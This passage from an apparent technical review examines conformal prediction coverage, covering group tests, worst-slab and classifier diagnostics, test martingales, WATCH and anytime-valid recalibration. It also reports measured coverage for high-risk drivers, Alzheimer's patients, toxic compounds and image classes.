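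Testing many groups at once produces false alarms. If a hospital tests 20 separate groups of 40 cases, and true coverage is 90% in all of them, the chance that at least one group has seven or more misses is about 88%. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of groups. A one-sided 5% test of a single group flags it at eight or more misses, while the corrected test of 20 groups flags a group only at 11 or more. At that stricter threshold, a group with a true coverage of 75% is flagged only about 42% of the time. If the hospital names its most hazardous group before the test, it can test that group alone at the full 5%.

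Correcting for selection is harder when someone picked a group because its coverage looked low, since nobody knows how many other groups they would have considered. The tester can instead search for groups with low coverage in one half of the data and measure their coverage in the other half.

### Searching for regions where coverage fails

Worst-slab coverage, which Cauchois and colleagues introduced in 2021, automates the search for subgroups with low coverage. It computes a weighted sum of each case's input variables and selects the cases whose sum lies between two limits (a slab). It tries many random sets of weights and reports the lowest coverage in any slab that contains at least a chosen share of the cases, such as 10%.

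The search exaggerates failures because it chooses the slab based on the results. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, simulated cases with eight inputs, one of which determined how widely the outcomes varied. Ordinary conformal intervals had the same width everywhere, so they covered too few outcomes where the variation was large. On 1,500 test cases, their worst-slab coverage was 74%, compared with 79% for ideal intervals that had exactly 90% coverage at every input. Even with 50,000 cases, the measure was unreliable for the ideal intervals.

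Worst-slab coverage can also miss a small group of cases with very low coverage. If 1% of all cases have zero coverage, they make up at most a tenth of a slab that contains 10% of all cases. If coverage is 90% elsewhere, the slab's coverage is at least 81%, and a search over slabs could find a value that low by chance.

Braun and colleagues propose a diagnostic that trains a classifier to predict, from the inputs, whether a prediction set will contain the outcome. If coverage is 90% at every input, no classifier can do better than always predicting a 90% chance. They call the improvement over this constant prediction the excess risk of the target coverage. The version they recommend has four steps.

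1. Divide the labelled test cases into several parts, such as five. For each part, train a classifier on the others.
2. Record whether the classifier predicts coverage above or below 90% for each case in the part it did not train on.
3. If it predicts coverage above 90%, score a hit as 0.1 and a miss as −0.9. If it predicts coverage below 90%, score a hit as −0.1 and a miss as 0.9.
4. Average the scores.

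With a perfect classifier and enough data, the diagnostic equals the average absolute difference between 90% and the coverage at each input. A weaker classifier gives a lower result on average, so coverage may be uneven even when the result is near zero. In the simulation, the diagnostic gave 9.1 points for the ordinary intervals, close to the true value of 9.8, and −0.5 for the ideal ones. A common alternative, which compares coverage between clusters of similar cases, gave 1.6 points for the ordinary intervals and 1.4 for the ideal ones, so it could not distinguish them.

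Averaging over the population can obscure a severe failure in a small group. In the earlier ambulance example, coverage was 45% for the 5% of calls from mountain roads and about 92% for the rest. A perfect classifier would give an excess risk of 4.5 points, the same as if half of all calls had 94.5% coverage and the other half 85.5%. The classifier's individual predictions may still help the analyst identify the mountain calls and then measure their coverage on fresh data. If a group is very rare, however, there may be too few misses to train the classifier.

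Both diagnostics also can't detect failures that depend on a variable not among the inputs, and neither measures coverage within groups defined by outcome. Prediction sets can have 90% coverage at every input even if they don't include death for most of the patients who die.

### Checking after every prediction

Repeating an ordinary test as results come in raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten equally spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and it approaches 100% as the checks continue. A test martingale avoids this problem by treating the test as a series of bets against exchangeability.

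1. When an outcome arrives, compute its conformal p-value. This is the number of calibration scores above the new score, plus a random fraction of those equal to it (including itself), divided by n + 1. Then add the new score to the calibration set.
2. Before seeing each p-value p, choose a bet ε of −1, 0 or 1. Start with a wealth of 1, and multiply it by 1 + ε(p − 0.5) after each p-value.
3. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches a limit c.

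A bet of −1 increases the wealth when errors are unusually large. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the wealth by 1.45, and one of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so the multiplier averages 1 for any bet. The wealth is therefore a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value.

The probability that such a wealth ever reaches c is at most 1/c (Ville's inequality). If the bettor stops as soon as the wealth reaches c, the expected final wealth is still at most 1, because stopping cannot make a fair game profitable. It is also at least qc, where q is the probability that the wealth reaches c, so q is at most 1/c. With c = 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, even if the operator checks after every case and has no planned stopping date.

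A change in the p-values can take many steps to detect. Suppose the share of p-values below 0.1 rises from 10% to 30%, and the p-values are spread evenly within the ranges below and above 0.1. A constant bet of −1 then increases the wealth by about 4.8% per step, so it grows from 1 to 100 in about 97 steps. Before the change, the same bet typically loses about 4.4% per step. If the change comes after 100 steps, the wealth has fallen to about 0.01, and detection takes nearly twice as long. Practical strategies spread the wealth across several bets to limit these losses.

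The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure starts a new bet with a wealth of 1 at every step and raises an alarm when the total wealth reaches c. Without a change, the expected total equals the number of bets started, so the average wait for a false alarm is at least c steps. A false alarm is eventually certain, but some bets always have nearly their full stake when a change occurs.

A test martingale compares new cases with old ones, so it cannot detect coverage that was poor from the start. If coverage of mountain calls had always been 45%, the data could still be exchangeable, and in that case an alarm would be no more likely than in a system that covered every group equally well.

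### WATCH: allowing for harmless shifts

A test martingale can also raise an alarm when cases become easier. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these alarms by computing p-values with the density-ratio weights of weighted conformal prediction. If the weights are correct and only the inputs have shifted, the weighted p-values are again uniform.

WATCH runs two martingales. One uses only the inputs, measuring how far each new case is from its nearest neighbour. The main one uses prediction errors and at first weights all calibration cases equally. When the input martingale crosses a set level, WATCH starts estimating density ratios with a classifier that it updates after every case. It uses the resulting weights in both the main martingale and the prediction intervals. WATCH raises an alarm only if the main martingale crosses its own limit.

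Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts sepsis risk from a patient's age. If more young adults arrive, reweighting can correct for the change because the calibration set already includes many of them. If the new patients are much older than those in the calibration set, reweighting fails, both martingales grow, and WATCH diagnoses an extreme covariate shift. If a new microbe is especially severe in children, only the main martingale grows, and WATCH diagnoses a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. If the inputs and this relation changed together, both martingales could grow, and WATCH would then diagnose only the covariate shift.

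In one experiment, the model predicted medical spending, and the mix of people changed after 500 of 3,000 test cases. Coverage did not fall below 90%, but an ordinary martingale raised an alarm. WATCH kept coverage at about 90% with narrower intervals and, on average over 200 runs, raised no alarm. In another experiment, the researchers altered the brightness of photographs. WATCH raised no alarm for mild changes, including one that set off the ordinary martingale, but it did when 70% of the images were altered most severely.

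The limit on false alarms assumes that the estimated density ratios are exactly right, so a poor estimate alone may cause an alarm. A revision of the paper also added the condition that a new case may depend on which cases came before it, but not on their order. To save computation, WATCH keeps the calibration set fixed once it starts adapting. The resulting p-values are not quite independent, because an unrepresentative set shifts them all in the same direction. Over a long run, this can raise the false-alarm rate.

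### Testing whether the miss rate has risen

WATCH's input martingale needs no labels, but it cannot distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Its main martingale needs labels to compute the errors, and any direct test of the miss rate needs them too. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) tests whether a model's average loss has risen by more than a tolerance the user sets. For coverage, the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit.

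1. Use labelled cases from before deployment to compute an upper confidence bound on the original miss rate.
2. After each new label, compute a lower confidence bound on the miss rate in deployment. These bounds form a confidence sequence, which means that they all hold at once with the stated probability.
3. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If the upper bound and the confidence sequence each fail with probability at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This guarantee holds even if labels arrive late or in batches and the deployment data keep drifting. Under drift, the test evaluates the average miss rate since monitoring began, so a long period with few misses can delay the detection of a recent rise.

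The user can also test against a fixed limit, such as a 10% miss rate, by tripling the wealth after each miss and multiplying it by 7/9 after each hit. The multiplier then averages 1 at a miss rate of 10% and less at lower rates, so Ville's inequality applies. At a miss rate of 30%, the wealth typically reaches 100 after about 30 cases. This bet is the best for a 30% miss rate, and a user who does not know the new rate would have to hedge and wait longer. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related method with a shorter expected delay for larger increases in risk.

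An operator can run this test on hazardous cases alone, and it can detect a group that had poor coverage from the start. But if one case in 100 is hazardous, collecting 30 of them takes about 3,000 predictions, and about nine of the 30 would be misses.

Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's tests on data in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changed. The table gives the average number of cases between the change and the alarm.

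| Data | WATCH, at most a 1% chance of ever a false alarm | Miss-rate test, same limit | WATCH, average of 20,000 steps to a false alarm | Miss-rate test, same limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was three to five times faster at detection than the miss-rate tests under the stricter limit on false alarms. Its lead was smaller under the looser limit, and they tied on the bicycle data. Martingales without weights were about as fast as WATCH, so the weights did not speed up detection, though they helped to avoid unnecessary alarms. Part of the advantage over the miss-rate tests probably comes from the p-values, which reflect the size of each error, whereas a miss-rate test records only hits and misses.

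### Recalibrating as data accumulate

The operator can also use new labels to recalibrate, but a guarantee for one calibration set does not extend to a whole series of them. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, note that with 500 calibration cases and a nominal level of 90%, the true miss rate exceeds 10% for 48% of calibration sets. A stricter threshold can reduce that share to 10% for any one size of calibration set. But if the operator recalibrates after every case, the true miss rate will almost surely exceed 10% repeatedly, no matter how large the set grows.

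Their method chooses the smallest threshold that misses at most a share α − γ(n) of the n calibration cases. For α up to 1/2, the safety margin is

γ(n) = 1.44 √(α(1 − α)h(n)/n), with h(n) = 2 ln(log₂(n/m) + 1) + ln(π²/(6δ)),

where m is the number of cases at which the margin first drops to α or below. Until then, the sets contain every outcome. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true miss rate is at most α for every n at once.

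With α and δ both 10%, m is 53. At 1,000 cases the margin is 3.4 percentage points, so the threshold is the 934th smallest score instead of the 901st. If the errors are normal, this makes the intervals about 12% wider. A margin that had to hold only at 1,000 cases would be 2.4 points. Hultberg and colleagues prove that no fixed schedule of margins that shrinks faster than √(ln ln n/n) can give the same guarantee. Their method requires independent draws from one distribution, or a distribution shift whose density ratio the analyst knows exactly.

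If the distribution can change in unknown ways, no method that uses bounded intervals can guarantee a low miss probability at every step. Fang (2026) proves this in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* by noting that the system issues its interval before the outcome arrives, and a change at that step can move the outcome outside any bounded interval.

Fang's method instead limits the average miss probability over all steps so far. ACI limits the number of actual misses, which may by chance be lower than the sum of the miss probabilities, and it allows some excess misses while it adapts. Fang's update adds a confidence margin to the miss count to account for chance, and keeps a reserve for the excess misses. If the working miss rate falls to zero or below, the method abstains by returning an interval that contains every possible outcome. With probability at least 1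 − δ, the average miss probability is at most α at every step, whatever changes occur.

The version that performed best in simulations abstains on the first 309 steps when α and δ are both 5%. Fang tested it on 500 simulated series of 10,000 steps, with abrupt changes after steps 4,000 and 7,000. In the median series, the running average of the miss probability peaked at 3.9%, compared with 5.9% for ACI and 7.9% for split conformal prediction. The method abstained on 16% of the first 4,000 steps and 3% of the later ones.

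Because a running average can hide a recent failure, Fang also offers a version that limits the average over a recent window. With a window covering the latest half of the record, it abstained on 46% of the first 4,000 steps and on 7% to 9% later. With a fixed window of 500 steps, it abstained on 96% of all steps. A 5% limit allows 25 misses in 500 steps, but the confidence margins alone exceed 25, so the method can meet the limit only by issuing about 25 bounded intervals per window.

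An operator could apply the running-average version to hazardous steps alone, if the inputs identify them. If hazardous steps make up 1% of all steps, the 309 initial abstentions would be spread over about 30,900 steps.

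## Measured coverage for people at higher risk

Researchers have measured coverage for high-risk groups of drivers and patients, and for potentially harmful chemical compounds. Average coverage was usually close to the nominal level, but coverage in these groups ranged from 4% to above nominal. The choice of model and nonconformity score explains much of that range, and some of the figures come from a few dozen cases.

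### Motorcyclists and unbelted drivers

The largest study uses police records of 4.04 million Texas crashes from 2017 to 2023, with one randomly chosen driver from each. Rafe and Das predicted how badly each driver was hurt on the police's five-level scale, which runs from no injury to death. They used 60% of the crashes to train seven models, 20% to calibrate them and 20%, or 810,082 drivers, to test them. The split was random, so a shift in the population cannot explain low coverage in any group.

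Before looking at the calibration outcomes, they divided the drivers into four strata: motorcyclists, drivers of other vehicles who wore no seat belt, belted drivers on rural roads with a speed limit of at least 55 mph, and a baseline stratum of everyone else. Motorcyclists were 1.1% of the test drivers and unbelted drivers 1.3%, so average coverage could reach 90% even if the prediction sets missed every outcome in both groups.

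With one threshold for all drivers, each model covered about 90% of outcomes overall. Six of the models covered 83.0% to 87.5% of outcomes for motorcyclists and 82.2% to 89.6% for unbelted drivers. Every model fell to 86.8% or lower in at least one of these groups, but not always in both. For example, a neural network called DLCON covered 86.8% for motorcyclists and 89.0% for unbelted drivers.

The seventh model, a set of gradient-boosted trees, did much worse. It covered 58.3% of outcomes for motorcyclists, 62.4% for the rural stratum and only 37.4% for unbelted drivers. Rafe and Das had trained it with class weights, which make rare severe injuries count for more. Analysts often do this when severe crashes are their main concern, but here it made the predicted probabilities much less accurate than those of the other models, so the 37.4% is an extreme result.

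At least 70% of the boosted trees' misses among unbelted drivers involved a less than serious injury or none, and many of those sets probably predicted an injury that was too severe. The trees missed about 6,470 of the 10,335 outcomes for these drivers. Across all four strata, they missed 13% of serious injuries and 18% of deaths, or about 1,900 cases.

Coverage also depended on the score. Rafe and Das mainly used a score based on cumulative probabilities, which makes every set a run of adjacent injury levels. They also tried one minus the estimated probability of each level. With that score and a single threshold, DLCON covered 93.2% of outcomes for motorcyclists and 92.1% for unbelted drivers, both above the nominal level, so coverage is not always low in dangerous groups. The boosted trees' coverage fell further, to 50.6% and 31.1%.

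Calibrating each stratum separately brought coverage to between 89.8% and 90.7% in all 28 combinations of model and stratum. Rafe and Das split the data into calibration and test sets 200 times, and coverage never fell below 88% in any stratum. Both small groups had plenty of calibration data, with 8,386 motorcyclists and 10,256 unbelted drivers.

Calibrating by injury level instead of by stratum gave coverage of only 63.0% for unbelted drivers with an ordered logit (a standard regression model for ranked outcomes) and 68.5% with DLCON. It also roughly doubled the average size of the prediction sets.

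Calibrating by stratum produced large sets for the groups at most risk. Depending on the model, the sets contained an average of 3.6 to 4.2 of the five levels for motorcyclists and 3.6 to 4.6 for unbelted drivers. In the baseline stratum, the average was about 1.4 for every model except the boosted trees. A set of four adjacent levels rules out only death or only the absence of injury, so an analyst learns very little from it.

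More detailed data might narrow the sets. When Rafe and Das added details such as airbag deployment, vehicle damage and whether the driver was thrown from the vehicle, the ordered logit's average set for unbelted drivers shrank from 3.77 levels to 3.19. The sets for motorcyclists stayed near 3.6, because most of these details concern people inside a vehicle. They suggest recording helmet use for motorcyclists, but did not test this.

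The guarantee applies to the injury level the police recorded, which may differ from the medical one. Rafe and Das cite a Wisconsin study in which the two agreed only about half the time. They also note that the same officer records both the injury and whether the driver wore a seat belt, so reporting habits may have contributed to the low coverage for unbelted drivers. When they enlarged the sets to allow for officers' errors, nearly every motorcyclist's set contained all five levels.

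### Other counties, later years and deaths

Calibrating by stratum protects only the groups the analyst defined. With the boosted trees and a single threshold, coverage was 33.8% for crashes at about 3 a.m. on roads with a 75-mph limit. Separate thresholds for combinations of speed limit and time of day raised this to 84.7%. But coverage on 30-mph roads at about 6 a.m. fell from 95.3% to 78.0%, because those crashes now shared a threshold with easier daytime ones. Rafe and Das chose the speed and time bands after examining the data, so they describe these results as illustrative.

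With calibration by stratum, coverage stayed close to the 90% target on later data. Rafe and Das trained the boosted trees on crashes from 2017 to 2021, calibrated them on crashes from 2022 and 2023, and tested them on crashes from the next two years. Coverage in the four strata ranged from 89.2% to 90.9%. Some of the differences from 90% were too large to be due to chance, so the later data were not quite exchangeable with the earlier data.

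Applying a threshold to new counties caused much larger losses in coverage. Rafe and Das set aside 54 of the 254 Texas counties and calibrated a single threshold for the boosted trees on the others. Coverage across all drivers in the 54 counties was 88.0%, a small loss, but half of those drivers were in Dallas County, where coverage was 91.7%. Coverage in the median county was 66.3%, and 42 of the 54 counties had less than 80%. The lowest coverage was 37.2%, in rural Roberts County, which had only 183 test records.

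Only part of this loss comes from moving to a new county, because the boosted trees already had low coverage on fast rural roads in the random split, and the county test used one threshold for everyone. Density-ratio weights brought coverage to between 87.2% and 92.2% in the 29 counties with at least 2,000 records, and enlarged the prediction sets by about 0.43 levels on average. The small rural counties with the lowest coverage had too few records for this weighting or for their own thresholds. Rafe and Das suggest pooling data from several years or several neighbouring counties.

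Even where coverage was 90% in every stratum, the sets were a poor screen for serious harm. The ordered logit's sets included neither serious injury nor death for 65% of the 13,641 drivers who were seriously injured or killed. The boosted trees' sets missed only 14% of these drivers, but included serious injury or death for 41% of all drivers, most of whom were unhurt or only slightly hurt.

Rafe and Das also used conformal risk control to limit the deaths omitted from the boosted trees' prediction sets, measured as a share of all drivers. Only 0.31% of the test drivers had died, so the sets could have omitted every death and still met limits of 1% to 10%. Under these limits, the sets omitted 62.4% of the 2,475 deaths. Lowering the limit to 0.05% of drivers reduced this to 16.2% of deaths.

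### Patients in Alzheimer's studies

Few high-risk groups have as much data as Texas motorcyclists. Rafe and Das report that in another of their studies, which used survey data, calibrating by group worsened the trade-off between set size and fairness. They attribute this to the groups' small size, 32 to 355 cases each.

Small groups are also a problem in forecasting Alzheimer's disease. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) used conformal prediction to raise average coverage for two measures of brain volume to nominal levels of 90%, 95% and 99%. Zhong and colleagues then examined whether coverage was low among patients at higher risk despite similar averages.

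The data came from 400 people in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), with up to 26 measurements at each visit, and 658 people in the OASIS-3 cohort, with up to seven. The measurements included proteins linked to the disease, signs of brain degeneration and scores on tests of mental function. Two models used a single visit to forecast these measurements 12, 24 and 48 months later. One was a latent ODE, which represents the disease as a continuous process and assumes a fixed level of noise. The other was a joint flow, which learns how all the measurements vary together. A visit counted as covered only if every available measurement fell inside its prediction interval.

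Zhong and colleagues examined nine attributes and fixed one group for each before looking at coverage. Five of the groups had a higher clinical risk:

- carriers of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease
- people with two copies of APOE4
- people already diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease
- people scoring above 4 on the CDR-SB, a scale on which higher scores mean worse dementia
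- people scoring below 24 on the MMSE, a test on which lower scores mean worse mental function

The other four were demographic: people aged 80 or over, people with at most 12 years of education, non-white people and men. The choice of men was arbitrary, because it was not clear which sex was at higher risk. OASIS-3 had no separate diagnosis group, so there were 17 groups across the two cohorts. With two models and nominal levels of 90% and 95%, this gave 68 combinations.

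Zhong and colleagues' detailed results contradict their abstract, in which they state that population-level bands had low coverage in 57 of the 68 combinations. They tested two standard methods, a single threshold for the whole population and a separate threshold for each group, and counted coverage as low if it was more than one point below the nominal level. For the joint flow, the single threshold gave low coverage in 15 of 34 combinations (44%), and separate thresholds did so in 24. Even if the single threshold had given low coverage in all 34 combinations for the latent ODE, its total would have been 49.

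The figure of 57 seems to count every combination in which at least one of the two methods failed. For the joint flow, at least 28 of the 34 combinations met this condition, nearly the same proportion. The main text also attributes the 57 failures to "a standard recipe", not specifically to the single threshold.

The separate thresholds gave the lowest coverage. In ADNI, with the joint flow and a nominal level of 95%, they covered 57.8% of visits by people with two copies of APOE4, 66.7% by people with low MMSE scores and 72.5% by people with high CDR-SB scores. The single threshold covered 95.6%, 95.6% and 87.5% of the same visits. The separate thresholds covered too few visits because the groups had too few calibration cases and the researchers replaced infinite intervals with the largest observed score. Across 1,346 groups of various sizes in ADNI, average coverage was within 0.2 points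 of the value given by the k/(n+1) formula.

The single threshold failed differently. Averaged over both models and cohorts, its coverage was 6.1 points below the nominal level in the clinical-risk groups (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9 points). The average shortfall in the demographic groups was zero, but some of these groups had low coverage. With the joint flow and a nominal level of 90%, coverage for people aged 80 or over was 85.4% in ADNI and 84.8% in OASIS-3. For non-white people it was 95.1% and 90.7%.

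The average shortfall of 6.1 points also depends on the model. With the joint flow, the shortfall in the clinical-risk groups averaged only about 2 points, so most of the 6.1-point average probably came from the latent ODE. At a nominal level of 95%, the joint flow's single threshold gave low coverage in only one of the nine ADNI groups, people with high CDR-SB scores.

At a nominal level of 90%, the single threshold covered 33 of that group's 40 test visits, or 82.5%. A shortfall of that size could be chance even if the visits were independent, and they may not be, because one person could supply up to three. Most of the other high-risk groups in ADNI were also small, with between 45 and 103 visits, so the average over many groups is stronger evidence of a shortfall than the result for any one of them.

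Zhong and colleagues repaired coverage in three steps.

1. They gave each group its own threshold, so that groups with larger errors received wider intervals.
2. They enlarged the calibration groups by dividing the participants into ten parts and training a separate model for each part, without using that part's data. To calibrate the intervals for one part, they pooled the errors from the other nine. This raised the typical number of calibration visits per group and forecast date from about 17 to about 78.
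3. If a group's threshold was still below the population's threshold, they used the population's instead.

With the joint flow, this raised coverage for people with high CDR-SB scores to 90.0% at a nominal level of 90%, and to 95.0% at 95%. Their intervals were 2.1 and 1.6 times as wide as those from a pooled single threshold. Across all 17 groups and both models, coverage averaged 4.3 points higher than with the original single threshold and 9.5 points higher than with separate thresholds. A method by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès gave nearly the same coverage but wider intervals for the clinical-risk groups.

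The repair has a weaker guarantee than its results suggest. It pools errors from different models, so the theorem guarantees average coverage of only 1 − 2α, minus a further term that depends on the number of parts. At a nominal level of 90%, the guaranteed coverage is less than 80%. The repair also fell short of the nominal 90% for patients with several risk factors. For APOE4 carriers with high CDR-SB scores, it raised coverage from 63.6% to 86.4%, but this group had only about 12 calibration visits.

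### Toxic compounds

Drug developers use similar methods to predict which compounds are toxic, and a missed toxic compound could harm patients. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, 2026) tested conformal prediction on four datasets of compounds, each with two classes. The tests used a random forest, a nominal level of 90% and ten random splits of each dataset.

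Across the four datasets, coverage of the rarer class was lower where that class was rarer. It was 89.4% where the class made up 46% of the compounds and 64.8% where it made up 23%. The rarer class was not a hazard in either of these datasets; in the second, it consisted of compounds that cannot enter the brain. The other two datasets concerned toxicity. Coverage was 38.9% for compounds that trigger a stress response in cells, which made up 16% of their dataset, and 4.2% for compounds that failed clinical trials because of toxicity, which made up 8% of theirs. Each test set had only about 28 of these failed compounds, so the prediction sets contained the correct label for about one of them per split.

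These results are close to the worst possible with 90% average coverage. The lowest possible coverage is about 38% for a class that makes up 16% of the data, where the measured coverage was 38.9%, and zero for a class that makes up 8%.

Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov explain the shortfall with a formula in which the rare class's shortfall equals the common class's excess coverage multiplied by the ratio of their sizes. But this only rearranges the formula for average coverage, so it does not explain why the common class has excess coverage. Rarity alone does not explain the shortfall either, since DLCON's coverage was within about a percentage point of the nominal level for unbelted drivers, who made up only 1.3% of the Texas data.

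The molecular results also varied with the model and the score, though less than the Texas results did. On the dataset of compounds labeled by whether they can enter the brain, coverage of the rarer class was 63.3% with a neural network that uses the molecule's structure and 72.4% with a language model trained on chemical formulas written as text. A different score raised the random forest's coverage to 74.6%. The random forest's coverage fell to 61.3% on molecules whose core structures were absent from the training and calibration data.

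The problem was not visible in the average accuracy. On the same dataset, the random forest gave a single label to 95% of compounds, and 89.7% of those labels were correct. For compounds in the rarer class, only 58.4% of the single labels were correct. Many of the mistakes involved common structures, such as a plain benzene ring, that occur in both classes.

When the researchers calibrated each class separately, coverage of the rarer class rose in three of the four datasets and hardly changed in the fourth, which was nearly balanced. It was then between 89.3% and 94.6% in all four. In the two toxicity datasets, however, the average set contained 1.49 and 1.75 of the two possible labels, so at least 49% and 75% of the sets, respectively, must have contained both labels, leaving the chemist to test those compounds in the laboratory.

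### Other health studies

Some groups had low coverage without being especially rare. In *Accelerometry-Derived Digital Biomarkers for Cardiometabolic Risk*, Felizzi (2026) used data on 1,381 American adults to predict three blood measurements from their physical activity, diet and other characteristics. One was HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months. With the TabPFN model and a nominal level of 90%, coverage for HbA1c was 88.4% overall but 71.9% for Mexican American participants. Coverage was at least 87% in every other group, and at least 90% for non-Hispanic Black participants, whom Felizzi describes as having a higher prevalence of cardiometabolic risk.

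The study had only 276 test participants. Mexican Americans made up 20.8% of the full sample, so the test set probably included about 57 of them, with about 16 misses. If their true coverage were 90%, 16 or more misses would occur in about one in 10,000 samples. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, even though Felizzi compared seven groups on three measurements. But the study used a single random split, and an unrepresentative calibration set could have lowered coverage for everyone. TabPFN's overall coverage for triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, was only 81.9%.

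Two journal articles report smaller differences. *A multi-stage stacking framework for accurate and interpretable life expectancy modeling* reports coverage of 94.8% for low-income countries and 95.0% overall, at a nominal level of 95%. In *Conformal prediction quantifies wearable cuffless blood pressure with certainty*, the intervals covered slightly too few of the daytime systolic blood pressure readings. Intervals were generally wider at night, perhaps because blood pressure varied more then.

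The table compares coverage across these studies in groups that are at higher risk or whose members may cause harm. The figures for drivers, patients and compounds use a single threshold for the whole population. Group sizes marked "about" are estimates based on the group's share of the full dataset or on the researchers' approximations.

| Group | Study | Nominal level | Overall coverage | Group coverage | Group size in test data |
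|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbelted drivers, boosted trees | Rafe and Das | 90% | 89.9% | 37.4% | 10,335 drivers |
| Unbelted drivers, DLCON | Rafe and Das | 90% | 90.0% | 89.0% | 10,335 drivers |
| Motorcyclists, ordered logit | Rafe and Das | 90% | 90.0% | 84.1% | 8,530 drivers |
| Motorcyclists, DLCON with the alternative score | Rafe and Das | 90% | 90.0% | 93.2% | 8,530 drivers |
| People with high CDR-SB scores, ADNI | Zhong and colleagues | 90% | about 90% | 82.5% | 40 visits |
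| People with two copies of APOE4, OASIS-3 | Zhong and colleagues | 90% | about 90% | 86.5% | 89 visits |
| People with two copies of APOE4, ADNI | Zhong and colleagues | 95% | about 95% | 95.6% | 45 visits |
| Compounds that trigger a stress response | Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov | 90% | about 90% | 38.9% | about 235 per split |
| Compounds that failed trials for toxicity | Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov | 90% | about 90% | 4.2% | about 28 per split |
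| Mexican American adults, HbA1c | Felizzi | 90% | 88.4% | 71.9% | about 57 people |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults, HbA1c | Felizzi | 90% | 88.4% | at least 90% | about 44 people |
| Low-income countries | *A multi-stage stacking framework* | 95% | 95.0% | 94.8% | not stated |

Low coverage in hazardous groups is probably less common than the table suggests, because researchers who report coverage by group are often looking for failures. Also, the two figures for compounds are for groups defined by their outcome, whereas drivers were grouped by other information in the crash record.

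### Low blood sugar

People with type 1 diabetes who take too much insulin can develop low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia, usually defined as below 70 mg/dL), which can cause seizures, coma or death. There seem to be no published figures on how often conformal intervals contain the true value in this range. If fewer than 10% of readings are that low, a method with 90% average coverage could miss all of them.

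Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, measured how often forecasts gave enough warning of a low-glucose episode, which is related to coverage. They used data from four clinical trials and set off an alarm when a model predicted low glucose within the next hour. They tuned the alarms on separate patients to give about two false alarms per patient per day. They counted an episode as detected if the alarm came at least 15 minutes before it began.

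On average, the forecasts detected 49.5% of episodes that began within 30 minutes of an insulin dose, and 67.6% of other episodes. Detection also varied between trials, with the best model detecting 49.5% of all episodes in a trial of children under six and 91.6% in a trial of people aged 14 to 71. These rates are for ordinary forecasts, so they do not show what conformal coverage would have been. But an insulin pump records each dose, so a conformal system could use a separate threshold for the 30 minutes after it.

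## Measured coverage for rare classes, driving manoeuvres and language models

Researchers have also found that coverage often varied widely between kinds of object in images, between driving manoeuvres, and between topics in language models' answers. Most of the groups with low coverage were hard to predict, but the studies do not show that they are dangerous.

### Image classes

A vision-language model can classify an image by comparing it with a text description of each class, so the user need not train it on labelled examples. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) tested CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, three such models dating from 2021 to 2023. They calibrated each model for 90% nominal coverage on half of the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set, which has 1,000 classes. The score of a label was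 the combined probability of that label and every label the model rated as more likely. They then applied the resulting thresholds to ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 drawings of each class.

Overall coverage of the drawings was about 86% with all three models, but coverage in the worst class was zero. Between 41% and 44% of classes had coverage below 90%, though chance could account for most of these. Even if true coverage were exactly 90% in every class, about 38% of classes would have six or more misses among their 50 drawings, which would put their measured coverage below 90%.

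To separate real failures from chance, Sharma and Dutta calculated a floor.

1. Assume that true coverage is 90% in every class, and simulate the number of hits among each class's drawings.
2. Record the coverage of the worst class.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times, and take the 2.5th percentile of the worst-class figures as the floor.

With 50 drawings per class, the floor is about 70%, so a class falls below it only with 16 or more misses. Between 100 and 120 classes (10% to 12%) did. Even if every class had a true coverage of 86%, the overall figure, only about one class in 1,000 would fall below the floor by chance.

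Coverage was lowest in the classes whose drawings the model most often misidentified, and the rank correlation between a class's coverage and the model's accuracy on it was about 0.7. The prediction set contained the true label 97% to 99% of the time when the model's top label was correct, but only 65% to 75% of the time when it was wrong.

A class's accuracy, confidence and coverage on photographs barely predicted its coverage on drawings, with correlations of only 0.06 to 0.19. An operator could not have identified the failing classes from these measures without labelled drawings.

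The failing classes were no rarer than the others, since every class has about the same number of drawings. But each class makes up only 0.1% of the collection, so missing every drawing in one class lowers overall coverage by 0.1 percentage points. Sharma and Dutta use "safety" in their title to mean coverage at the nominal level in each class. They did not choose classes because they were dangerous, or measure harm. Their results are evidence about classes that are hard to recognise, and a dangerous class would be at similar risk only if it were also hard to recognise.

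Coverage can vary widely between classes even without a shift. On ImageNet photographs not used for calibration, the worst class had coverage of about 20%. The researchers also calibrated and tested the models on photographs of 196 types of car. CLIP identified 64% of the cars correctly, and its coverage was 90% overall but 18% for the worst type. SigLIP identified 91% correctly, and its coverage for the worst type was 52%, just below the floor of 56% for that dataset. On photographs of 101 kinds of food, each of the three models identified 86% to 92% correctly, and the worst classes had coverage of 78% to 81%, close to the floor of 80%.

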